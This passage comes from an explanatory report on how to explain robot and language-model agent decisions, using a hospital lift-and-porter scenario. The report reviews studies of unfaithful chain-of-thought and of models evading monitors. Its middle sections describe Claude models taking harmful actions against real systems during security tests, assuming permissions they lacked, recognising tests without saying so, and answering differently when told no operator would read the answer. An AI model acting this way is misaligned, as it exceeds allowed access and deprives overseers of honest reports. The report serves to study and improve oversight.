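Another approach is to train a surrogate, a simpler, readable model that imitates the component. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues did this for autonomous boats in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*. They ran ten simulated missions and collected 5,056 examples of a boat's behaviour, each with five recorded facts, such as the boat's current objective and whether it had found an obstacle. They used these examples to train a decision tree, a series of simple questions, to predict which of six behaviours the boat would show. A program then turned the facts behind each prediction into a sentence.

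The tree was correct about 90% of the time in simulation and 99% of the time on 1,331 examples from a trial with two real boats on the Charles River in Boston. The trial may have been easier, because it did not include one of the behaviours that the tree had confused with others in simulation. Gavriilidis and colleagues think most of the errors arose because the boats' software used an internal state that was not recorded, and a surrogate can learn only from recorded data.

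These percentages measure how often the tree predicts the right behaviour, not whether it does so for the right reason. In the hospital, few recent calls and quiet hours probably coincide on most days. A surrogate that used only the time of day could therefore predict nearly every change to saving mode, even if the network relied entirely on recent calls. Its predictions would be wrong only on unusual mornings, which are the ones people investigate.

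One of the boat explanations was false. The tree relied on a progress signal and failed to detect that a survey had already begun. For the same prediction, the tree used three of the recorded facts, but the Shapley values attributed the prediction only to the current objective. If two methods disagree about why a small tree made a prediction, neither reliably explains the boat's decision.

Surrogates are still useful for giving operators a general idea of what a component does. For a single important decision, running the component itself on changed inputs is better.

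### What a language-model agent leaves behind

A language-model agent produces text about its own decisions, which makes it look easier to explain than a forecast. In the hospital's trial scheduler, the second agent received the report "waiting" and sent no porter. An investigator might have three different texts about this:

| Text | What it might contain | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The report "waiting", and no call to the tool that sends porters | A record of what the agent received and did |
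| Written reasoning | "The robot is waiting for its lift, so the delivery is on track." | Text the model wrote before acting, which may have influenced the action |
| Later account | "I sent nobody because lifts usually arrive within a minute." | A new answer, written after the event in response to a question |

The transcript can be incomplete, but it does not depend on the model's description of itself. The later account is the weakest of the three. The model writes it by reading the transcript, much as an outsider would, and the process that produced the decision may not be the one that produces the account. The company may also have replaced the model since the decision.

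*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, compares how the model Claude added 36 and 59 with how it explained the calculation. When asked, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. Researchers found two parallel calculations inside the model, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. During training, Claude had probably learned the school explanation from people's writing and its own method of calculation separately.

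Montese doubts that purpose-based explanations of language-model agents can ever be reliable, because the models learn to predict the next piece of text. That may be too pessimistic, since experiments can test whether a stated reason affected the decision.

### Does written reasoning mention what mattered?

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

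If a model's reasoning does not mention an influence, this is therefore only weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a hint did or did not sway the model. If the model mentions 25% of the hints that sway it and none of the others, the chance that the hint mattered, given that the reasoning does not mention it, is

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43

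Reading the reasoning and finding nothing has lowered the estimate only from 50% to 43%.

The main reply is that copying a hinted answer takes no working out, so the model has no need to write about it. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier experiments but made the unwanted behaviour hard enough that a model had to work through it in writing. The written reasoning then revealed the behaviour. Models could learn to hide what they were doing, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor.

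The two results are compatible because whether a model's written reasoning reveals an influence depends on whether the model needs to write in order to use it. This also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models mentioned hints less often on the harder of two sets of questions, since a hint is as easy to copy on a hard question as on an easy one. Deciding whether to send a porter takes little reasoning, so the trial scheduler's written reasoning might easily omit what determined its decision. An agent that has to reconcile five companies' logs would probably reveal more about what influenced it.

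But newer models need to write out less reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A hospital that has checked how informative its agents' reasoning is should therefore repeat the check whenever it changes the model.

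An agent's account of its work could also leave out facts, such as a missing file that blocked a task. This is easier to detect than a missing reason, because a failed attempt to open a file normally appears in the transcript. An investigator can list the failed tool calls and check whether the agent's final report mentions each one.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, to avoid relying on what the model writes. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand the full mechanism of a network by breaking it into parts that people could interpret. According to Lindsey, a complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains a similar change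 that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

Cammarata (2026) is more hopeful, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, investigators could build explanations from neurons they understand, but they would still have to work out how thousands of them combined to produce one decision about a porter.

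Turning activations into text has gone better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model under study. The first, V, turns an activation x into a written description. The second, R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both copies so that

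R(V(x)) ≈ x

A description that omits important information makes the activation harder to rebuild, so the descriptions tend to become more informative. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not written this down. The researchers supported the findings with other methods.

However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description can contain invented details that do not harm the reconstruction. Even a true description shows what information was present in the model, which may not be what determined the action. For example, the scheduler's activations could have contained "the lift may not come" without that information affecting the action.

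Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in monitors that run on its products, according to Lindsey, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools also require access to the model's activations, so a hospital that rents a model from another company can usually use them only with that company's help.

### How Anthropic inferred its models' reasons

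*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, combines all these kinds of evidence. Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic wanted to know why the models had carried on despite signs that the systems were real.

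Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, appeared on 30 July and suggested, based on the models' written reasoning, that they had believed the systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew this inference as too strong because it relied on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. The newer report uses four methods, and the results for one model, Claude Mythos 5, show how strong a conclusion each method can support.

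In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. It clearly identified new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could recognise such evidence, so something in the context changed how it interpreted it. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because the fresh copies had not been told that there was no internet access, and the researchers asked them a direct question that they did not ask in the original run.

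The researchers stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this in up to about 88% of answers soon after it committed to a harmful plan, but this fell to about 15% within a couple of hundred actions. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when promised that no operator would read the answer (27% of cases, compared with 13%), so its answers are poor evidence of a fixed belief.

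In reruns of edited transcripts from one decision point, stronger evidence that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that they might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model took the harmful step in about 45% of runs either way. Doubting that the systems were simulated was therefore not enough to stop it, whatever its reasoning suggested. One unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped that step in every run, although in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

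In 44 of the 234 actions where the model described its surroundings as simulated, text that a tool generated from the model's activations contained a signal that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's text can be made up.

The reruns are the strongest evidence because, like other replays with one event altered, they show what changed the model's behaviour. They are even clearer for an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had written that its target was real but assumed it was allowed to attack it. Further evidence that the target was real barely changed how often the model acted against it (67% of runs, compared with 69% before). A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero. These results are good evidence that the model's assumption about permission mattered.

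A third, internal model stopped its attack just after writing that it recognised a real company. When the researchers restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, and it never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one. The stated reason did make a difference, but a reader of the original transcript would have greatly overestimated how reliably it led the model to stop.

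These experiments are limited because the reruns began partway through, sometimes after the model had already done harmful things. In reruns of more than one step, another model simulated the outside systems' responses, and language models graded most of the answers. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, but it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to the transcripts and staff. The evidence supports the claim that Mythos 5 interpreted the signs in a biased way, but support for the further claim that it knew the systems were real remains weak. Anthropic itself asks what it would mean for a model to hold a belief.

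An agent's reasoning can mislead a language model that judges its traces. In the report, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which led it to treat the targets as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. It makes sense to have a judge assess the actions before it sees the agent's reasons.

### From past decisions to future ones

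An explanation of one decision does not show what the component will do next time. For a written rule, a developer can usually work this out from the rule and the expected inputs. For a language-model agent, somebody has to run the current version many times in new situations. Anthropic built a simulated version of its security test and found severely harmful actions in 82% of runs with Mythos 5, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. These rates may not carry over to real systems. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated.

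The table sets out the evidence needed for claims about the lift's forecast and the trial scheduler.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | The scheduler's agent received "waiting" and sent no porter | A complete transcript, checked where possible against another component's log | The agent's own summary of its work |
| What made a difference | With the usual number of recent calls, lift 2 would have stayed in service | Runs of the same version with only that input changed; for agents, many changed and unchanged runs | An attribution score, or a mention in the written reasoning |
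| Why it was chosen | The network forecast low demand because it had learned that ten o'clock is quiet | For a rule, the executed rule and the values it tested, plus design documents for its purpose; for a learned forecast, tests with changed inputs, plus the training data; for an agent, edited reruns that agree with its reasoning and, if available, its activations | A plausible account given on request |
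| What would be chosen next | The agent will send a porter the next time a lift is unavailable | For a rule, the rule and the expected inputs; otherwise, repeated runs of the current version in realistic new situations | A correct explanation of one past decision |

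## Testing explanations on the people who use them

An accurate explanation can still be useless to an operator who has two minutes to decide about a porter. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give it to operators and see what they do. Few have done this for interacting machines, partly because, as Beyer and colleagues' review found, few self-explaining systems exist. The evaluation of AXIS used a language model in place of human readers.

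### Four measures

Researchers who test explanations measure four things. Satisfaction is what people think of an explanation, usually as a rating of clarity or trust. Understanding is whether they can tell why something happened, or predict what would happen in a changed situation. For example, a tester could ask the robot's developer whether a three-minute waiting limit would have saved the delivery, to which the correct answer is no. Task performance is whether people do their own job better, such as sending a porter in time. Appropriate reliance, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it, is whether they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

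An explanation can improve one measure without improving another. All 30 people who compared the retirement-home robot's answers preferred one containing a false statement, so they were satisfied but misinformed. An operator who learns at 10:09 why the lift did not come understands the delay but can't prevent it. Another operator may send a porter whenever the screen recommends it, without understanding why, and will do well as long as the recommendations are right.

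That last case makes reliance hard to measure. Suppose a share q of the advice is right, and people accept right advice with probability a and wrong advice with probability b. Their share of right decisions is

qa + (1 − q)(1 − b)

If an explanation makes people more willing to accept any advice, so that a and b both rise by d, this share changes by d(2q − 1). The share therefore rises whenever more than half the advice is right, even though people have become no better at telling good advice from bad.

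Something like this happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. A more detailed breakdown of the advice and written explanations together raised the appropriate-reliance score from 61.8% to 66.9%. The groups differed in how often they followed the AI, not in how well they distinguished correct advice from flawed advice. With q at 0.75, a rise of 10 percentage points in both a and b would produce a gain of this size. Someone who accepted everything would have scored 75%, more than any group's average. A test should therefore report a and b separately, and use a − b to measure how well people tell correct advice from flawed advice.

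### People working with several robots

In *CE-MRS*, Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024) had 22 people check rescue plans for a dump truck, two fire trucks and an ambulance. Each person reviewed six plans, four of which were based on a description of the robots and tasks with five planted errors, such as a wrong speed or a missing robotic arm. Participants could ask why a particular robot had not been given a particular task. Half received CE-MRS's contrastive explanations, which state whether the alternative is possible and how much longer it would take. The other half received tables from an earlier method.

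The CE-MRS group corrected 62.7% of the errors, compared with 29.5% in the other group, and made fewer unnecessary changes (1.3 on average, compared with 5.2). It did better on errors in the robots' equipment and the tasks' requirements, but the groups did not differ significantly on errors in speeds. In the paper's examples, the earlier method returns only an error message when the alternative is impossible, so part of the advantage may come from getting any explanation in those cases. No group worked without explanations, so the study didn't measure how much either method helps compared with having none.

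After finishing, participants judged whether the plan was now correct. Only 18.2% of these judgements were right in the CE-MRS group and 22.7% in the other group. Since 75% of the CE-MRS scenarios still contained an error, most participants had apparently stopped too early, believing they had found everything. Schneider and colleagues note that neither method was designed to help with this judgement, and leave it to future work. The judgement matters a great deal to operators, who often have to approve a plan and have no time to repair it.

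In *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pandya, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), participants played two computer games with robot partners. In one, a maze, the person and a robot had to open doors for each other. In the other, the person and two robots had to cross paths without colliding. Before playing, participants saw captioned pictures of the key moments in a strategy, a video that paused at those moments, a plain video, or nothing. The analysis covered 43 people.

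In the maze, both kinds of explanation with key moments made the first game faster than no explanation did, while the plain video made no significant difference. In the crossing game, all three explanations helped. Maze participants did not rate the teamwork as significantly smoother, even in the groups that finished faster. At the end, everyone played with a new robot that did not announce its strategy, and the earlier explanations made no significant difference in either game. Pandya and colleagues suggest that practice had already prepared everyone for the new partner. With only 7 to 14 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

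Neither study asked people who run robots what they want to know. *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning* (Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with four experts and questionnaires from ten, covering work on warehouses, mines and computer games. The experts wanted to know, for example, why a robot waited so long, why there was a deadlock, and why the same area was always congested. They criticised sample explanations for focusing on one robot and leaving out its effects on the others. Several said that trouble often starts with one core event that spreads. An explainer that assumes a single core event could miss one of the hospital's two independent lift problems.

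Brandao and colleagues did not test whether answering these questions helps anyone. They name on-site engineers as likely users of explanations but leave studying them to later work, and maintainers still seem to be missing from the research of 2025 and 2026. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 participants supervised a robot exploring simulated tunnels. Novices, intermediate users and experts differed in when they intervened and how they decided, so a test of explanations should balance experience between its groups.

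The evidence on understanding is better for single robots. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, showed 70 non-experts a simulated robot failing to move an object, and asked them what caused the failure and how to fix it. Participants were better at finding the cause when the explanation added that the object was hidden from view than when it said only "Robot could not find the object". Mentioning the robot's last successful action also helped, compared with giving no explanation. These results support adding the lift's mode to the scheduler's "waiting".

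### Developers debugging language-model agents

Researchers have tested several debugging tools on developers since 2025, mostly with small groups. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, which lets a developer return to an earlier message in a multi-agent run, edit it and continue from there. Six people described the errors in one failed run with the full tool and in another with a reduced version that could not rewind. Their descriptions were equally good with both versions, but five of the six preferred the full tool. In a second part, eight people tried to steer a failing team of agents to the right answer. Only two succeeded within 30 minutes, but the group rated the rewind feature 4.9 out of 5.

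*DiLLS* (2026) describes a tool that summarises a run at three levels: the plans, the actions in each plan and the individual operations. Twelve developers named 3.67 failures on average with the tool and 2.25 with an ordinary log, and their confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5. Three developers examined each case under each condition, and all three named 58% of the failures found with the tool, compared with 20% of those found with the log. But the researchers had no correct answers to compare these diagnoses with, so the developers may have agreed because they were right or because they had all read the same summary.

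Wang and colleagues had eight people try both XAgen and ordinary logs and dashboards. Participants rated XAgen higher, but the researchers left objective measures for future work. Some participants copied the reasons given by XAgen's language-model judge into their agents' instructions. This saves time if the judge is right, but judges often choose the wrong step, and the study did not test whether participants would notice such mistakes.

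Two studies of single agents scored participants against known correct answers. *AgentStepper* (2026) presents a debugger that can pause an agent at each call to a model or tool, and tests it with twelve students and doctoral researchers. Those with the debugger identified bugs in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for those with logs, but the two groups understood another run about equally well (median scores of 67% and 64%). The paper reports a significant difference for both bugs. However, each comparison was between three people out of five and one out of six. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.24 for those counts, so chance could easily explain the difference.

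*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result. Twenty users of coding agents answered questions about what had happened in a run and what had gone wrong. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with an interactive diagram, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76% with the usual log, taking 100 seconds.

None of these five studies deliberately gave developers a wrong explanation, so they reveal little about over-reliance.

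### Explanations of wrong advice

Other experiments have tested this, mostly by having people answer questions or classify pictures with an AI's help. In a large experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether correct or not. In work by Si and colleagues, cited in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who received ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answer was wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their facts or logic.

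*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people identified architectural styles with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations made them perform worse both during the task and afterwards, when they worked alone. In a similar experiment on identifying birds, incorrect explanations harmed non-experts most.

Explanations can also help people reject wrong advice. In the experiment on language models, people relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested links from a chatbot's claims to the analysis steps behind them. Compared with no explanation, the links tended to make people judge correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. Showing the program code instead worked less well for incorrect claims,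 presumably because the code was harder to read. The experiments measured how accurate people thought the claims were, and people may still act on a claim they doubt.

These findings are compatible. An explanation can help people reject wrong advice if it includes something they can check quickly and that looks different when the advice is wrong. More fluent text may only give them more reason to believe the advice. For example, "Lift 2 is in service and on its way" sounds equally convincing whether or not a cleaning robot is blocking the door. A link to a picture of the door would show the operator whether it is blocked, if they have time to open the link.

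General warnings are a weaker remedy. Another experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Among 400 participants, each reduced over-reliance in some settings but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some groups became more confident after poor decisions.

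### A test for the hospital

The hospital could test the operator's view in a simulation with two groups of operators, assigned at random but balanced for experience. One group has the view. The other has the present screen, which shows "waiting". Both can open the same records and a camera picture of the lift door, so the view is the only difference. Each operator handles 40 timed deliveries over two sessions:

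| Deliveries | Actual situation | What the view shows | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Lift is coming and its door is clear | The same | No porter |
| 16 | Lift is in saving mode | The same | Send a porter |
| 4 | A robot is blocking the lift door | Wrong: the robot can board | Send a porter |
| 4 | Lift is back in service | Wrong: still in saving mode | No porter |

The operator has 110 seconds for each decision, the time from 10:05:10, when the message would have appeared, to 10:07. The operator should also have other work to do. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), for example, people supervised two driverless vehicles, took over from them at some obstacles and flagged objects. Without other work, operators would probably check more records than they do on a normal morning. They may also be unusually careful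 because one explanation in five is wrong, so the test could underestimate over-reliance.

The testers can measure understanding with freeze probes, as *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) did with people working alongside a robot. The testers stop the simulation without warning and ask the participant what is going on. Because this interrupts the participant's decision, they should do it only in a few extra deliveries that don't count towards the other results.

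Developers and maintainers need separate tests that give them hours instead of seconds. The hospital can test developers on failed runs of its trial scheduler where replays have confirmed a repair, so the correct answer is known.

| Measure | Operator | Developer | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Would you want this view on a busy shift? | Would you use it for the next failure? | Would you use it for the monthly review? |
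| Understanding | Can the robot board lift 2, and what is still unknown? | What would the second agent have done with a clearer report? | How many of the 19 delays would keeping lifts in service have prevented? (Nine) |
| Task performance | Porters sent in time, and unnecessary trips | Time to a repair that works on replay | Delays prevented by the chosen change in a simulated month |
| Appropriate reliance | Decisions when the view is right and when it is wrong | Rejecting a view that names the wrong agent | Rejecting a table that blames saving mode for all 19 delays |

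The wrong explanations for developers and maintainers give a false cause, because readers who believed it would fix the wrong thing. Participants must be able to detect the error from the linked records. For example, the maintainer could open the 19 deliveries and find that saving mode was involved in only ten.

For operators, the most important result is how often they fail to send a needed porter in the four deliveries where the view is wrongly reassuring. Suppose operators without the view miss 40% of these porters, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is about

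n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² × [1 + (m − 1)r] / m

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, m is the number of such deliveries per person, and r is the correlation between one person's decisions. With one delivery each, the hospital would need 95 operators per group. With four each and r = 0.3, which is a guess that a pilot study should check, it would need 45. Even with an unlimited number of deliveries per person, it would still need 29 at that value of r.

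Most hospitals don't have 90 operators, so several would have to run the test together. With ten operators per group, the test could reliably detect only a very large rise, from 40% to about 80%. Yet ten per group would be enough to show that the view cuts missed porters from 40% to 10% in the 16 deliveries where it correctly reports saving mode. A test with only enough operators to detect the benefit could therefore easily miss the harm.

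The explanation view does harm if operators who have it miss more porters than operators without it in deliveries where the view is wrongly reassuring, even if they like it and make more correct decisions overall. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the view is safe, so the hospital should look at the largest increase in missed porters that the confidence interval allows.

Whether the view does more harm than good depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose that, among deliveries that need a porter, a correct view reduces missed porters by 30 percentage points and a wrong one increases them by 20. The view then causes more late medicines than it prevents only if it is wrong in more than 30/(30 + 20), or 60%, of these deliveries. But if experienced operators already miss very few porters, a correct view might reduce missed porters by only 2 points, and the threshold falls to 2/(2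 + 20), or about 9%.

The hospital should also add a final session in which nobody has the view. If the operators who used it earlier do worse than the others, they have probably lost the habit of checking the lift themselves, which would matter on any day the view is unavailable.
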